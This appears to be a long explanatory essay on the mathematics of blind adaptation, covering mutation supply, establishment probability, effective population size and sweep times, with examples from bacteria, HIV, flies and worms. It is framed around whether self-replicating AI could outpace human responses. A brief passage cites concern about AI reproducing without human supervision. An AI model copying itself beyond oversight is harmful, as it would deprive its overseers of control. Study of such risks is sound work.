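# How population size, mutation and generation time limit the speed of blind adaptation, and whether AI agents would escape those limits

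## Blind adaptation and the argument from its slowness

Evolution by natural selection changes a population over generations because some members leave more descendants than others, and the descendants inherit whatever made the difference. It explains why organisms fit their surroundings. It is a form of blind adaptation, which means improvement through variation and selection alone, without foresight of which variants will succeed. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out the mathematics around 1930 and so founded population genetics, the study of how variants rise and fall in number. Their theory, as extended by later biologists, implies limits on the speed of blind adaptation that depend mainly on population size, how often new variants appear, how much better the good ones reproduce, and generation time.

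Those limits matter outside biology because many things that adapt blindly do harm. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and insects to pesticides, so people have to find replacements. So far people have mostly kept up, and one common explanation is that evolution is slow. Whether that explanation is right, and whether it would apply to software that copies itself, depends largely on population size, mutation rate and generation time.

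### Variation, inheritance and selection in a flask

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists them: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants propagate more successfully.

All three are easy to see in a long-running experiment with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Richard Lenski started it in 1988 with 12 flasks, and he and his successors have kept it going, with some interruptions, ever since. It has reached 82,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). Each day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, in which glucose is the food that runs out first. The cells then multiply a hundredfold, back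 to about 500 million, and stop until the next day (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, 2024). This hundredfold growth takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), each of which counts as one generation.

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two, and the daughter cells inherit the copies, including any errors, which are called mutations. Lenski's starting strain acquires roughly one new mutation per thousand genomes copied. The cells cannot swap genes with one another, so all the variation comes from mutation.

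Harmful mutations outnumber the few helpful ones, but a helpful mutation can let cells start growing sooner. The original strain took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, while its descendants start almost at once and so get more of the glucose. The pipette takes cells at random, so it transfers more of the better ones only because they have become more numerous in the liquid.

Mutations in bacteria arise by chance, but well into the twentieth century some microbiologists believed roughly that bacteria change because they need to. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, credits a 1943 experiment with changing that view. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed each one to a virus that kills the bacteria. If exposure had caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead,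 many cultures had few or none, and an occasional one had a great many, as one would expect if a resistant mutant had arisen by chance early in that culture's growth, before there was any virus to resist. Selection explains why resistant cells took over after the exposure, but not why they existed.

### The quantities that set the pace

Izutsu and colleagues supply nearly all the numbers for a single flask.

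| Quantity | Meaning | Value in one flask |
|---|---|---|
| Population size, *N* | Number of individuals | 5 million just after a transfer, 500 million by the next |
| Mutation rate, *U* | Chance, per individual per generation, of a new mutation of a given kind | About 1 in 1,000 for any mutation; about 1.7 in a million for a beneficial one |
| Selection coefficient, *s* | Proportional reproductive advantage per generation | About 0.012 for an average beneficial mutation in the original strain |
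| Generation time | Average time from one round of reproduction to the next | About 3.6 hours over the whole day; about 1 hour while the cells are growing |

Some authors count every mutation in the mutation rate and others count only the beneficial ones, and here the two figures differ by a factor of several hundred. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) uses *U* for the rate of beneficial mutations and cites estimates for bacteria of between one in ten million and one in ten thousand per generation, with typical selection coefficients of 0.01 to 0.05. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks fall inside both ranges.

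Park and colleagues define fitness as the number of offspring an individual can expect to have. If a parent has fitness *w*, an offspring with a new mutation has fitness *w*(1 + *s*). In their basic model, the population has a constant size *N*, and the parent of each new individual is drawn at random from the previous generation. An individual with fitness *w* is drawn with probability *w*/(*N* *w̄*), where *w̄* is the average fitness. Multiplying everyone's fitness by ten would leave these probabilities unchanged, so only fitness relative to the rest of the population matters. A relative advantage compounds over time, and a lineage with *s* = 0.05 grows about 130-fold relative to its competitors in 100 generations.

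Lenski's group measures fitness by growing an evolved strain and its ancestor in the same flask and dividing the evolved strain's growth rate by the ancestor's. A result of 1.05 means that the evolved strain doubles 1.05 times for each doubling of the ancestor, so its numbers rise by about 3.5 per cent relative to the ancestor's in each ancestral generation. A "5 per cent" advantage on this scale therefore corresponds to *s* ≈ 0.035 in the model, and using *s* = 0.05 makes the calculated spreading time too short by a factor of about 1.4.

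Because fitness is relative, a population can keep gaining it without doing better in any absolute sense. *The stagnation paradox* shows this with Lenski's bacteria. The evolved populations have an advantage over the ancestor only when the two compete. When grown separately, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor, partly because their cells have become larger.

### Harm as a by-product

Selection favours whatever reproduces. A variant's effects on others influence selection only if they change how many descendants it leaves, so a damaging variant is just one whose success happens to harm people.

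Disease is the clearest case of blind adaptation. *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* (Miller and Metcalf, 2022) defines virulence as the rate at which a disease kills, and argues that virulence alone never benefits a pathogen, because death either cuts transmission short or comes too late to affect it. Selection can raise virulence only when virulence is linked to transmission, for example when a virus that multiplies faster both spreads more easily and destroys more of the host's cells. The link was present in the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which was 43 to 82 per cent more transmissible than earlier strains and had a fatality rate about 55 per cent higher. It was absent in the D614G mutation, which probably improved transmission but, according to clinical data, did not change how ill people became. Selection would have favoured both because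 they improved transmission, regardless of their effect on virulence.

Sometimes the host has even less influence on how a pathogen evolves. Many bacteria that infect people opportunistically can live well elsewhere, and *Within-host evolution decreases virulence in an opportunistic bacterial pathogen* describes "coincidental" selection among them, in which traits that help a free-living bacterium against predatory protozoa may also help it in a host.

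Biologists once expected pathogens to become mild because they depend on their hosts, but this idea, called the avirulence hypothesis, lost ground. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts how experiments failed to confirm a universal trend and theorists described situations in which virulence persists.

Selection favors successful variants, whether or not they cause damage. A damaging variant must first be successful, so whatever limits the arrival and spread of successful variants also limits evolved damage. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about how fast such damage could evolve.

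### The argument from slowness

Charles Darwin thought evolution too slow to observe directly. "We see nothing of these slow changes in progress", he wrote in *The Origin of Species*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on the website Read the Sequences, gives a modern version of this view with figures. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 1 per cent advantage needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, roughly the number of humans in hunter-gatherer times. At 25 years a generation, that is nearly 70,000 years. A human programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

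The reassuring conclusion that people draw from such comparisons is seldom set out in full. It has roughly this form:

1. Pathogens and pests do harm without foresight.
2. They adapt over many generations, so a new harmful variant takes a long time to arise and spread.
3. People can usually detect a new variant and counter it before it does unbounded harm.
4. So blind optimisers, meaning processes that improve by variation and selection alone, are manageable.

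The claim about foresight is hard to dispute. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. This premise is not reassuring, because it means that something can be dangerous without being intelligent. Any explanation of why the danger stays limited has to come from the other two premises.

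The claim about detection and response concerns institutions, and it is easier to satisfy than it looks because it only rules out "unbounded" harm. According to the figures Miller and Metcalf cite, COVID-19 had caused more than 243 million cases and more than 4.9 million deaths by October 2021, yet that harm was bounded. Anyone who thinks "manageable" should mean less harm than that has reason to reject the argument even before considering software.

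The second premise also has a weakness, because it treats a number of generations as if it were a length of time. Yudkowsky's 2,763 generations would take nearly 70,000 years in humans, but less than 14 months in Lenski's flasks, and under two days if a generation lasted one minute. Adaptation could therefore need thousands of generations, as the theory requires, and still happen very quickly.

The forum essay *Evolution is dumb and slow right* reports that people in technical AI safety tend to dismiss evolution as a poor algorithm that took four billion years to get as far as humans. The essay accepts both points but argues that they have little bearing on code. Humans take about two decades to produce the next generation, and organisms can pass on DNA only under tight physical constraints, whereas a program can send a copy of itself across the planet within seconds. Hendrycks similarly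 notes that scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and expects that AI systems could adapt even faster.

Fast copying does not guarantee fast adaptation, though. Selection requires differences between copies, so it cannot act on a million identical ones, and a variant that takes a second to copy may need a month before its advantage shows. Researchers disagree about how near the danger is from evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that reproduce with inherited variation and so can undergo selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call for immediate regulation in *Reply to Boudry*. *The Selfish Machine* is more sceptical, but still grants that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

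### Adaptation time against response time

The argument depends on how adaptation time compares with response time. Adaptation time is how long a useful variant takes to arise and then spread. Response time runs from a harmful variant's first appearance to the wide use of an effective countermeasure, so it includes any time that passes before anybody notices the variant.

adaptation time = time to arise + time to spread

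To see why the sum matters, and not just the spreading, take some invented figures. Suppose that a harmful variant needs 100 days to spread once it has appeared, and that a successor able to evade the countermeasure takes 200 days to turn up after it. A response that takes 80 days arrives before the variant is common. One that takes 250 days arrives late, and people suffer in the meantime, but the countermeasure still works on most of what is circulating. After 300 days the successor has had time both to arise and to spread. A response that takes 400 days therefore delivers a countermeasure against a type that has largely gone, and if every round goes the same way people never catch up. (Real populations are messier, since several new variants may be on the rise at once.)

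Either the wait for a beneficial mutation or its spread through the population can take up most of the adaptation time. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* (Stanek, Cooper and Lenski, 2009) describes one mutation in Lenski's flasks, a single extra letter of DNA that raised fitness by about 5 per cent. It spread through its population between generations 500 and 1,500, and those five months or so were a good part of the total time. Citrate, by contrast, was in the liquid from the first day as a second possible food, but *E. coli* cannot normally use it when oxygen is present. Only one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so, after about 31,000 generations, and nearly all of that time was spent waiting.

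Population size and mutation rate mostly affect how long a useful mutation takes to appear, and the size of its advantage mostly affects how long it then takes to spread. Both times are counted in generations, so generation time determines how many days they take. It doesn't affect the response time, which depends on how long people need to notice a problem, agree on what it is, and make and distribute a remedy. Shorter generations therefore make adaptation faster relative to the response, unless people also respond faster.

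People can sometimes prevent adaptation by changing the environment faster than a population can evolve. Lenski describes an experiment in which H. A. Lindsey and colleagues exposed populations of *E. coli* to rising concentrations of an antibiotic. The bacteria evolved high-level resistance when the concentration rose slowly, but when it rose quickly, some populations died out before they could evolve it.

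## Mutation supply: how long until a useful variant appears

Adaptation begins with the wait for a useful variant. Mutations of a given kind arise *NU* times per generation, where *N* is the population size and *U* is the mutation rate. This product is called the mutation supply. If the mutation supply is 0.1, such a mutation appears about once every ten generations.

A useful mutation usually has to arise more than once before it lasts, because each time it starts in a single individual, which may die without offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. In Lenski's experiment, for instance, the daily transfer discards 99 per cent of the cells, including most that carry a new mutation. The wait for a useful mutation whose descendants survive is therefore usually much longer than 1/(*NU*) generations.

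### Why most beneficial mutations die out

Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces the calculation to Fisher, who treated the carriers of a rare mutation as a separate line of descent. In a population of constant size, the average individual leaves one successor, while a carrier with advantage *s* leaves 1 + *s* on average. Fisher assumed that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with this average, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. A carrier then leaves no offspring with probability *e*^[−(1 + *s*)]. That is 33 per cent for a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage and 37 per cent for one with no effect, so even a large advantage hardly improves a mutation's chance of surviving the first generation.

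Haldane extended this in 1927 to find the chance *P* that the line never dies out. A mutant's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, and with Poisson numbers of offspring this gives

1 − *P* = exp[−(1 + *s*)*P*]

For small *P*, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)*P* + (1 + *s*)²*P*²/2. Solving for *P* gives 2*s*/(1 + *s*)², which is close to 2*s* when *s* is small. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving. With a 10 per cent advantage the rule gives 20 per cent and the exact solution is 17.6 per cent. As Charlesworth remarks, students are often surprised that so useful a mutation usually disappears, however large the population. (The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had solved the same problem in 1845, for the survival of family names.)

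Nearly all the risk of losing a useful mutation by chance comes while it is rare. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, then 50 copies give about a 64 per cent chance that at least one does, and 150 copies give 95 per cent. Establishment, the point at which chance is unlikely to eliminate the mutation, therefore depends on the number of copies and hardly at all on population size. In a population of a million, 150 copies are only 0.015 per cent of the total, so a variant can be almost certain to spread long before anyone is likely to notice it.

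The factor of 2 comes from the Poisson assumption. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the more general rule, 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If a few individuals leave most of the descendants, the variance is high and more good mutations disappear. With a variance of 10, a 1 per cent advantage gives only a 0.2 per cent chance of survival. Population growth raises the chance of survival, because every carrier then leaves more than one successor on average.

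### The waiting time

Successful mutations arise at the rate at which mutations appear times the fraction that survive. The average wait is the inverse of this rate:

waiting time ≈ 1/(*N* × *U* × 2*s*) generations

Doubling any one of the population, the mutation rate or the advantage halves the wait. *N* is the number of copies of the gene, so for animals with two copies of each gene it is twice the number of individuals.

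A mammal population of 10,000 carries 20,000 copies of a gene. If a particular change to one letter of that gene happens once in 100 million copyings (*U* = 10⁻⁸), it arises 0.0002 times per generation, or about once every 5,000 generations. If the change gives a 1 per cent advantage, only one in 50 such mutations survives, so the average wait for one that does is 250,000 generations, or more than six million years at 25 years a generation. The wait varies widely because mutations arise at random. About 37 per cent of such populations would wait longer than the average, and about 5 per cent more than three times as long.

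This calculation is pessimistic because it counts only one exact change. Often many different mutations would do the same job, and *U* should then include all of them. If 100 different changes were equally useful, the mammal's wait would fall to 2,500 generations. Lenski's flasks each hold 5 million cells at their lowest point in the day. With a beneficial mutation rate of 1.7 in a million and an average advantage of 0.012, the formula gives a wait of about five generations, less than a day, for a beneficial mutation of any kind.

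The mutation rate can also change. Bacteria without a working *mutT* gene mutate at least 50 times as often as normal ones, so useful mutations should appear in them at least 50 times as fast. Changes that slow mutation are rarer, but *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (Green, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports one in *E. coli*, the deletion of the gene *nudJ*. The team counted cells resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin in many parallel cultures, much as Luria and Delbrück had done with resistance to a virus. The deletion cut the mutation rate about sixfold in sparse cultures but only about twofold in dense ones. It also shifted the mix of mutations towards resistant types that grow less well.

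A drug with the same effect might delay resistance, and Green and colleagues suggest looking for one. By the formula, a sixfold cut in *U* makes the wait six times as long. That could mean years in a small population, but it makes little practical difference where the mutation arises hundreds of times a day. The bacteria might also evolve to counteract such a drug. Two of the five *nudJ* strains the group examined had already returned to the normal mutation rate, and both had picked up further mutations in other genes.

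### Every single change, every day

An HIV infection is at the opposite extreme from the mammal. In *HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995), the virologist John Coffin argues that during the years when untreated patients often have no symptoms, the virus is infecting and killing large numbers of cells, which the body replaces. He concludes that the enormous number of replication cycles contributes even more to the virus's genetic variation than its high mutation rate does.

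In *HIV-1 Dynamics In Vivo*, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996) estimated that a patient with HIV produces about 10 billion virus particles a day and that a viral generation lasts 2.6 days. They fitted a mathematical model to the amount of virus in the blood of five patients who had just started a drug that blocks one of the virus's enzymes.

Most of those particles never infect a cell. HIV's copying errors arise mainly when it converts its RNA into DNA inside a newly infected cell, so mutation supply depends on the number of newly infected cells. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* gives about 100 million newly infected cells a day and an error rate of 3 in 100,000 per base (one letter of the genetic code). About two-thirds of the errors swap one base for another, so the rate of swaps is 2 in 100,000 per base. Each base can change into any of three others, so if all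 three are equally likely, a particular swap at a given base has a chance of about 7 in a million per newly infected cell.

100 million cells × 7 in a million ≈ 700 copies a day

Each possible single-base change therefore arises in one patient about 700 times a day on average. Even a change a hundred times rarer than average would arise several times a day. If a change gave a 1 per cent advantage, about 14 of the 700 copies would start lasting lineages.

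Other estimates lead to the same conclusion. *Inferring HIV Escape Rates from Multi-Locus Genotype Data* cites a total of about 40 million infected cells in a chronically infected patient. According to *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo*, an infected cell lives 2.2 days on average, so about 18 million cells must be newly infected each day to maintain that total. At that rate, a typical single-base change would arise more than 100 times a day. The mutation rate may also be higher than assumed here. *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* estimates 9.3 errors per 100,000 bases from virus in patients' blood, several times the cell-culture figure of about 2 per 100,000 reported in *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1*.

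When a single mutation is enough for HIV to adapt, then, the time that mutation takes to arise does not support the argument from slowness. Any delay has to come from the time the variant needs to spread.

### Variants that were already there

A useful variant can exist before conditions change. In Luria and Delbrück's cultures, some bacteria were already resistant and only had to multiply. Biologists call such differences standing variation.

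The number of resistant copies present before treatment depends on how much the mutation lowers reproduction when the drug is absent. If it lowers reproduction by a fraction *c*, selection removes that fraction of the copies each generation, while mutation adds *NU* new ones. The two balance at about *NU*/*c* copies. In HIV, 700 new copies a day make about 1,800 per generation, so a mutation that lowers reproduction by 10 per cent would be present in roughly 18,000 infected cells before the first dose. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* cites several quantitative studies that also imply resistance is more likely to exist before treatment than to appear during it. Partly for this reason, doctors give several HIV drugs at once, so that a virus needs several mutations to escape them all.

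Insects can adapt equally quickly. *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* reports that the diamondback moth, a pest of cabbages, evolved resistance to diamides, a new class of insecticides, within two years of their introduction. The review cites this as a case where resistance probably came from standing variation.

New mutations still matter when there is plenty of standing variation. Vázquez-García, Salinas and colleagues (2017) crossed two very different yeast strains, one from West African palm wine and one from North American oak bark, for 12 rounds in *Clonal Heterogeneity Influences the Fate of New Adaptive Mutations*. The crosses produced at least 10 million genetic combinations. They then grew populations of about 10 million cells for 32 days, or about 54 generations, in one of two drugs that slowed growth without stopping it.

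At first the cells with the best existing combinations became more common. In rapamycin, one of the drugs, cells with the oak strain's version of a single gene grew 36 per cent faster than cells with the palm wine strain's version. Later, cells with new mutations in the genes that the drugs target took over much of each population. Both sources contributed substantially to the final gain. But standing variation made it harder for new mutations to spread, because each one had to outgrow the best combinations already present. A mutation that would have succeeded in a uniform population could fail in a varied one, where 2*s* overstates its chances.

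### Which population size to use

For *N* in the formula, population geneticists generally use effective population size, because a head count is often wrong. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same random fluctuation as the real one. They commonly estimate it from the differences between individuals. In a species with two copies of each gene, if two copies of a gene are picked at random from the population, the fraction of harmless sites at which they differ should be about 4*N*μ, where μ is the mutation rate per site.

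Humans differ at about 0.06 per cent of such sites. With μ = 10⁻⁸, this implies an effective size of 15,000, close to the 10,000 in the mammal example. But more than 8 billion people are alive, carrying over 16 billion copies of each gene. At the same mutation rate, any given single-base change that is compatible with life now arises about 160 times per generation. Using the effective size estimated from diversity would therefore greatly overestimate the wait for a new mutation in people today.

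The discrepancy arises because diversity builds up slowly and reflects the distant past. Over many generations, the effective size is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, so small sizes count most. Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, give the example of a fly population that numbers 10 billion for 90 per cent of the time and 100,000 for the other 10 per cent. Its long-term effective size is only about a million, but a new insecticide would usually be applied when there are 10 billion flies.

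The group tested this idea on *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly. In the 1950s and 1960s, farmers began using organophosphates and carbamates, insecticides that attack an enzyme in the nervous system. Certain changes in *Ace*, the gene for that enzyme, make flies resistant. The flies have gone through at most 1,500 generations since the insecticides came into use.

The usual estimate of the flies' effective population size was about a million. The mutation rate is about 2.5 in a billion per site, and only one of the three possible changes at a site gives resistance, so a particular resistance mutation should arise about once every 600 generations. To establish within 1,500 generations on average, it would need an advantage of at least 20 per cent. An insecticide could give resistant flies that large an advantage, but Karasov and colleagues found far more than one successful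 mutation.

The researchers sequenced the gene in 93 strains from several continents. About 40 per cent of the recent strains from North America and Australia carried resistance mutations, and some carried three. The same mutation also appeared on different genetic backgrounds, which suggested that it had arisen more than once, because the surrounding DNA should have been much the same everywhere if resistance had spread from one ancestor. In Australia the mutation was in a version of the gene that the researchers did not find in North America, where it was in a different version that was common there. A third background, in Africa, suggested another separate origin.

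The local backgrounds suggest that resistance did not come from variation already present before the flies left Africa. Resistant flies also reproduce 5 to 20 per cent less well when there is no insecticide, so a population with an effective size of a million would usually contain no resistant copies, and the chance of adapting from existing ones would be below 1 per cent. The group also checked that *Ace* does not mutate unusually fast.

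Karasov and colleagues ran simulations that varied the strength of selection, migration between populations and the mixing of genes. They could reproduce the observed pattern only with a mutation supply at least ten times, and more likely 100 times, the accepted figure. They concluded that the recent effective population size was probably at least 100 million. One gene is limited evidence about a whole species, but the repeated origins are hard to explain with a small population.

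The formula shows how much this correction matters. The table gives average times for one particular base change, using *s* = 0.01 to calculate establishment.

| Population | The change arises | It establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal, *N* = 10,000 | Every 5,000 generations | Every 250,000 generations |
| Fruit fly, long-term size of 1 million | Every 600 generations | Every 30,000 generations |
| Fruit fly, recent size of 100 million | Every 6 generations | Every 300 generations |
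| HIV in one untreated patient | About 700 times a day | About 14 times a day |

The flies' wait for a useful variant falls from at least 1,000 years to between 10 and 15 years, assuming 20 to 30 generations a year, as Karasov and colleagues do.

If most flies die each winter, or only a few find somewhere to lay eggs, the effective number of parents may be far below the number of flies in summer. Karasov and colleagues therefore treat the head count as an upper limit on the relevant recent population size, and recommend estimating that size from cases of rapid adaptation.

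### Does a larger population adapt faster?

A direct test is to keep populations at different sizes and expose them to the same threat. Hellinga, Trubenova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans*, using a roundworm about a millimetre long and ivermectin, a drug that paralyses it. Vets and doctors use ivermectin widely against the worm's parasitic relatives, some of which have become resistant.

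The researchers set up 72 populations, 24 with 200 worms each, 24 with 1,000 and 24 with 2,000. Half the populations of each size received ivermectin. Every four days, about one generation, they cut each population back to its original size. They raised the dose in small steps, but only after all 12 treated populations of a given size had grown at least tenfold at the current dose and were moving freely.

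| Worms per population | Final dose tolerated | Measured resistance compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 nM | 7.8 times |
| 1,000 | 12 nM | 8.7 times |
| 2,000 | 15 nM | 9.4 times |

The doses are in nanomoles per litre (nM), and the experiment lasted 38 or 39 generations. The right-hand column comes from a separate test of the dose that stops half the larvae from developing. A population ten times larger tolerated nearly twice the dose, but was only about 1.2 times as resistant in the separate test. The untreated worms did not become resistant.

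The experiment supports an effect of population size, but it is a weak test of the waiting-time formula. The populations began with plenty of variation because the researchers had treated some of the founding worms with a chemical that causes mutations and had mixed in worms from another laboratory. The populations of 200 may simply have lost more of this variation by chance. The 12 populations of each size also moved to higher doses together, at the pace of the slowest, so they do not give 12 independent measurements of speed. The researchers also used smaller dose increases for the populations of 200 to keep them from dying out, which may itself have slowed their progress to higher doses.

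Hellinga and colleagues also simulated the experiment with each population moving at its own pace and starting without resistance. Larger populations adapted faster on average, but results varied widely by chance. Some populations never got past 2 nM, while others, including some with only 200 worms, reached 15 nM within 40 generations. After 80 generations, the median was 15 nM for populations of 1,000 and 2,000, and 10 nM for populations of 200. Size therefore affected the speed of adaptation more than the final result. One reason is that the model contained only three mutations of large effect, and a population that had all three gained little from further mutations. Competition between mutations in different lineages may also have reduced the advantage of the largest populations.

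The evidence for natural populations comes from comparing genomes. In *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020) studied 50 species in ten groups of animals, including primates, rodents, ants, mussels and flies. They measured how fast each species' proteins had changed relative to silent DNA changes, which leave proteins the same. They used the variation within each species to estimate how much protein change would have occurred without adaptation, and took the rest as adaptive. If mutation supply limits adaptation, species with more genetic diversity, a sign of larger populations, should have a higher rate of adaptive protein change.

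Among close relatives in the less diverse groups, species with more genetic diversity had higher estimated rates of adaptation. The rhesus macaque, for example, has three times the genetic diversity of humans, and its estimated rate was more than three times as high. The relationship was steep in primates, rodents, ants and birds, but nearly flat in flies and absent in mussels. This pattern fits the result for insecticide resistance, since populations that already have enough mutations should gain little from more. The statistical support is moderate, because across all groups together, the relationship within groups was clearly significant only when the researchers left out mutations affected by a known bias in how cells repair DNA.

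In comparisons between distant groups, however, primates and ants had somewhat higher adaptive rates than mussels and flies, despite having much less genetic diversity. Rousselle and colleagues suggest that small populations accumulate more slightly harmful mutations by chance, which leaves more damage for later mutations to repair. This kind of analysis counts these repairs as adaptation, although they may only restore a species to its earlier fitness. A high rate of adaptive change in proteins therefore does not show that a species would respond quickly to a new threat.

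Rousselle and colleagues acknowledge, citing the work on insecticide resistance, that genetic diversity also reflects old population crashes. Their comparison covers the long periods over which species diverged, so it is much weaker evidence of how quickly a species whose population has recently grown very fast, such as humans, would produce a useful mutation now.

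## Generation time: how long a useful variant takes to spread

Once a useful variant is established, its spread is much more predictable than its arrival, and a short formula approximates how many generations the spread takes.

### The shape of a sweep

Suppose that carriers of a variant leave 1 + *s* descendants for every one that a non-carrier leaves. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. With a single carrier, the ratio starts at 1 to *N* − 1. Park and colleagues treat the sweep as complete when only one non-carrier remains, and by then the ratio has grown by a factor of (*N* − 1)². The time *t*, in generations, therefore satisfies

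(1 + *s*)ᵗ = (*N* − 1)²

*t* = 2 ln(*N* − 1)/ln(1 + *s*) ≈ (2/*s*) ln *N*

The approximation works when *s* is small and *N* is large. With a 1 per cent advantage and a population of a million, it gives 2,763 generations, the figure in Yudkowsky's essay.

The carriers' share of the population, *x*, changes by about *s* × *x* × (1 − *x*) per generation. While carriers are rare, they compete almost entirely with non-carriers, and their share grows exponentially. Growth slows later because carriers increasingly compete with one another. The result is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. With a 5 per cent advantage in a population of a million, the stages of this curve take the following times.

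| Stage of the sweep | Generations |
|---|---|
| From one copy to 1 per cent | 184 |
| From 1 to 50 per cent | 92 |
| From 50 to 99 per cent | 92 |
| From 99 per cent to the last non-carrier | 184 |

The variant is in the minority for half of the 553 generations. For two-thirds of that half, it makes up less than 1 per cent of the population, and a sample of 100 individuals would usually not include it. During the last 184 generations, it only replaces the remaining 1 per cent of the old type, which rarely matters. Some authors therefore leave out the second half. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*, for example, counts a mutation as having spread once it makes up a large fraction of the population, and notes that complete replacement takes about twice as long.

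Population size has little effect on the length of a sweep, because the useful variant grows exponentially while it is rare and the old one declines exponentially once it is rare. Going from a million individuals to a billion makes the sweep only 50% longer. Each doubling of the population adds about 1.4/*s* generations, or 28 in this example, whereas doubling the advantage halves the sweep time.

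The formula somewhat overestimates how long a variant takes to spread, because it ignores chance at the start. The lines that survive have usually grown faster than average in their first few generations. According to Park and colleagues, a surviving line grows as if it had started with about 1/(2*s*) copies, which is ten for a 5 per cent advantage. Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves*, prove a similar result for a standard model of a population of constant size. They also show that the end of a sweep mirrors its beginning, with the old type declining steadily to about 1/*s* individuals before chance quickly eliminates it. They estimate the total time at about (2/*s*) ln(*Ns*) generations, which shortens the 5 per cent example from 553 generations to 433, and Yudkowsky's from 2,763 to about 1,840.

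Both formulas give averages for a single variant with a constant advantage. Charlesworth calculates in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) that individual sweeps can vary substantially in duration, even in very large populations.

Lenski's bacteria provide a rough check on both formulas. For the mutation that Stanek and colleagues tracked, with *s* ≈ 0.035 and *N* = 5 million, the simple formula gives about 880 generations and the corrected one about 690. The mutation actually spread between generations 500 and 1,500, which is consistent with both estimates.

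### From generations to calendar time

The table applies the simple formula to several organisms, assuming a population of a million and a variant with a 5 per cent advantage in each case. *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) gives the two *E. coli* generation times, and *Chronic infections can generate SARS-CoV-2-like bursts of viral evolution without epistasis* (Rodríguez-Horta, Strahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the 10 hours for a virus. The other generation times are round figures for illustration, since real ones vary with species, climate and food.

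| Organism | Generation time | Time to reach half the population | Whole sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in the laboratory | 20 minutes | 4 days | 8 days |
| RNA virus, cell to cell | 10 hours | 4 months | 8 months |
| *E. coli* in the wild | 15 hours | 6 months | 11 months |
| RNA virus, person to person | 5 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| Mosquito | 3 weeks | 16 years | 32 years |
| Rat | 6 months | 140 years | 280 years |
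| Tree | 25 years | 6,900 years | 13,800 years |

Every row uses the same 553 generations, so the times differ only because of generation time. Even within one species the difference can be large. A useful variant takes about 45 times as long to spread in *E. coli* in the wild as in rich laboratory broth.

A fixed advantage of 5 per cent makes the comparison fair, but it is too low for many of the cases that worry people. For example, an insecticide that kills most susceptible mosquitoes can give resistant ones a much larger advantage. The approximation is inaccurate for an advantage of 50 per cent (*s* = 0.5), but the exact formula gives 68 generations, or about four years instead of 32.

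*Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps* estimates that a beneficial variant in a billion Icelandic cod would take about 20 generations, or 100 years, to replace the alternative, with most of the rise happening in 15 to 20 years. Twenty is roughly the natural logarithm of a billion, without dividing by *s*, so the estimate is reasonable only if the advantage is extremely large. With a 5 per cent advantage, the formula would give more than 800 generations, or over 4,000 years.

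### Which generation to count

The two rows for an RNA virus differ by a factor of 12 because a virus reproduces at two levels. Inside a person, it enters a cell, makes copies and releases them. Rodríguez-Horta and colleagues put this cycle at about 10 hours for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Between people, a generation is the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. The same researchers use 2 to 9 days for ordinary cases.

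The right generation time to use depends on where the variant is spreading. It is the length of the virus's cycle in cells when a drug-resistant HIV variant is taking over inside one patient, but the time between one person's infection and the next when a COVID-19 variant is taking over a country, because each infected person then counts as one member of the population.

A short cycle inside the body is not enough to make the virus adapt quickly across a country. A published reply to Soni and colleagues about variation in the virus within patients applied the sweep formula to a single infection. With assumed advantages of 1 to 10 per cent and effective populations of 1,000 to 100,000, a sweep would take between 106 and 1,520 cycles, or 45 to 644 days. Most people clear the virus long before that. A new infection also usually starts from very few virus particles, so most of the variation that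 arose in the previous host is lost.

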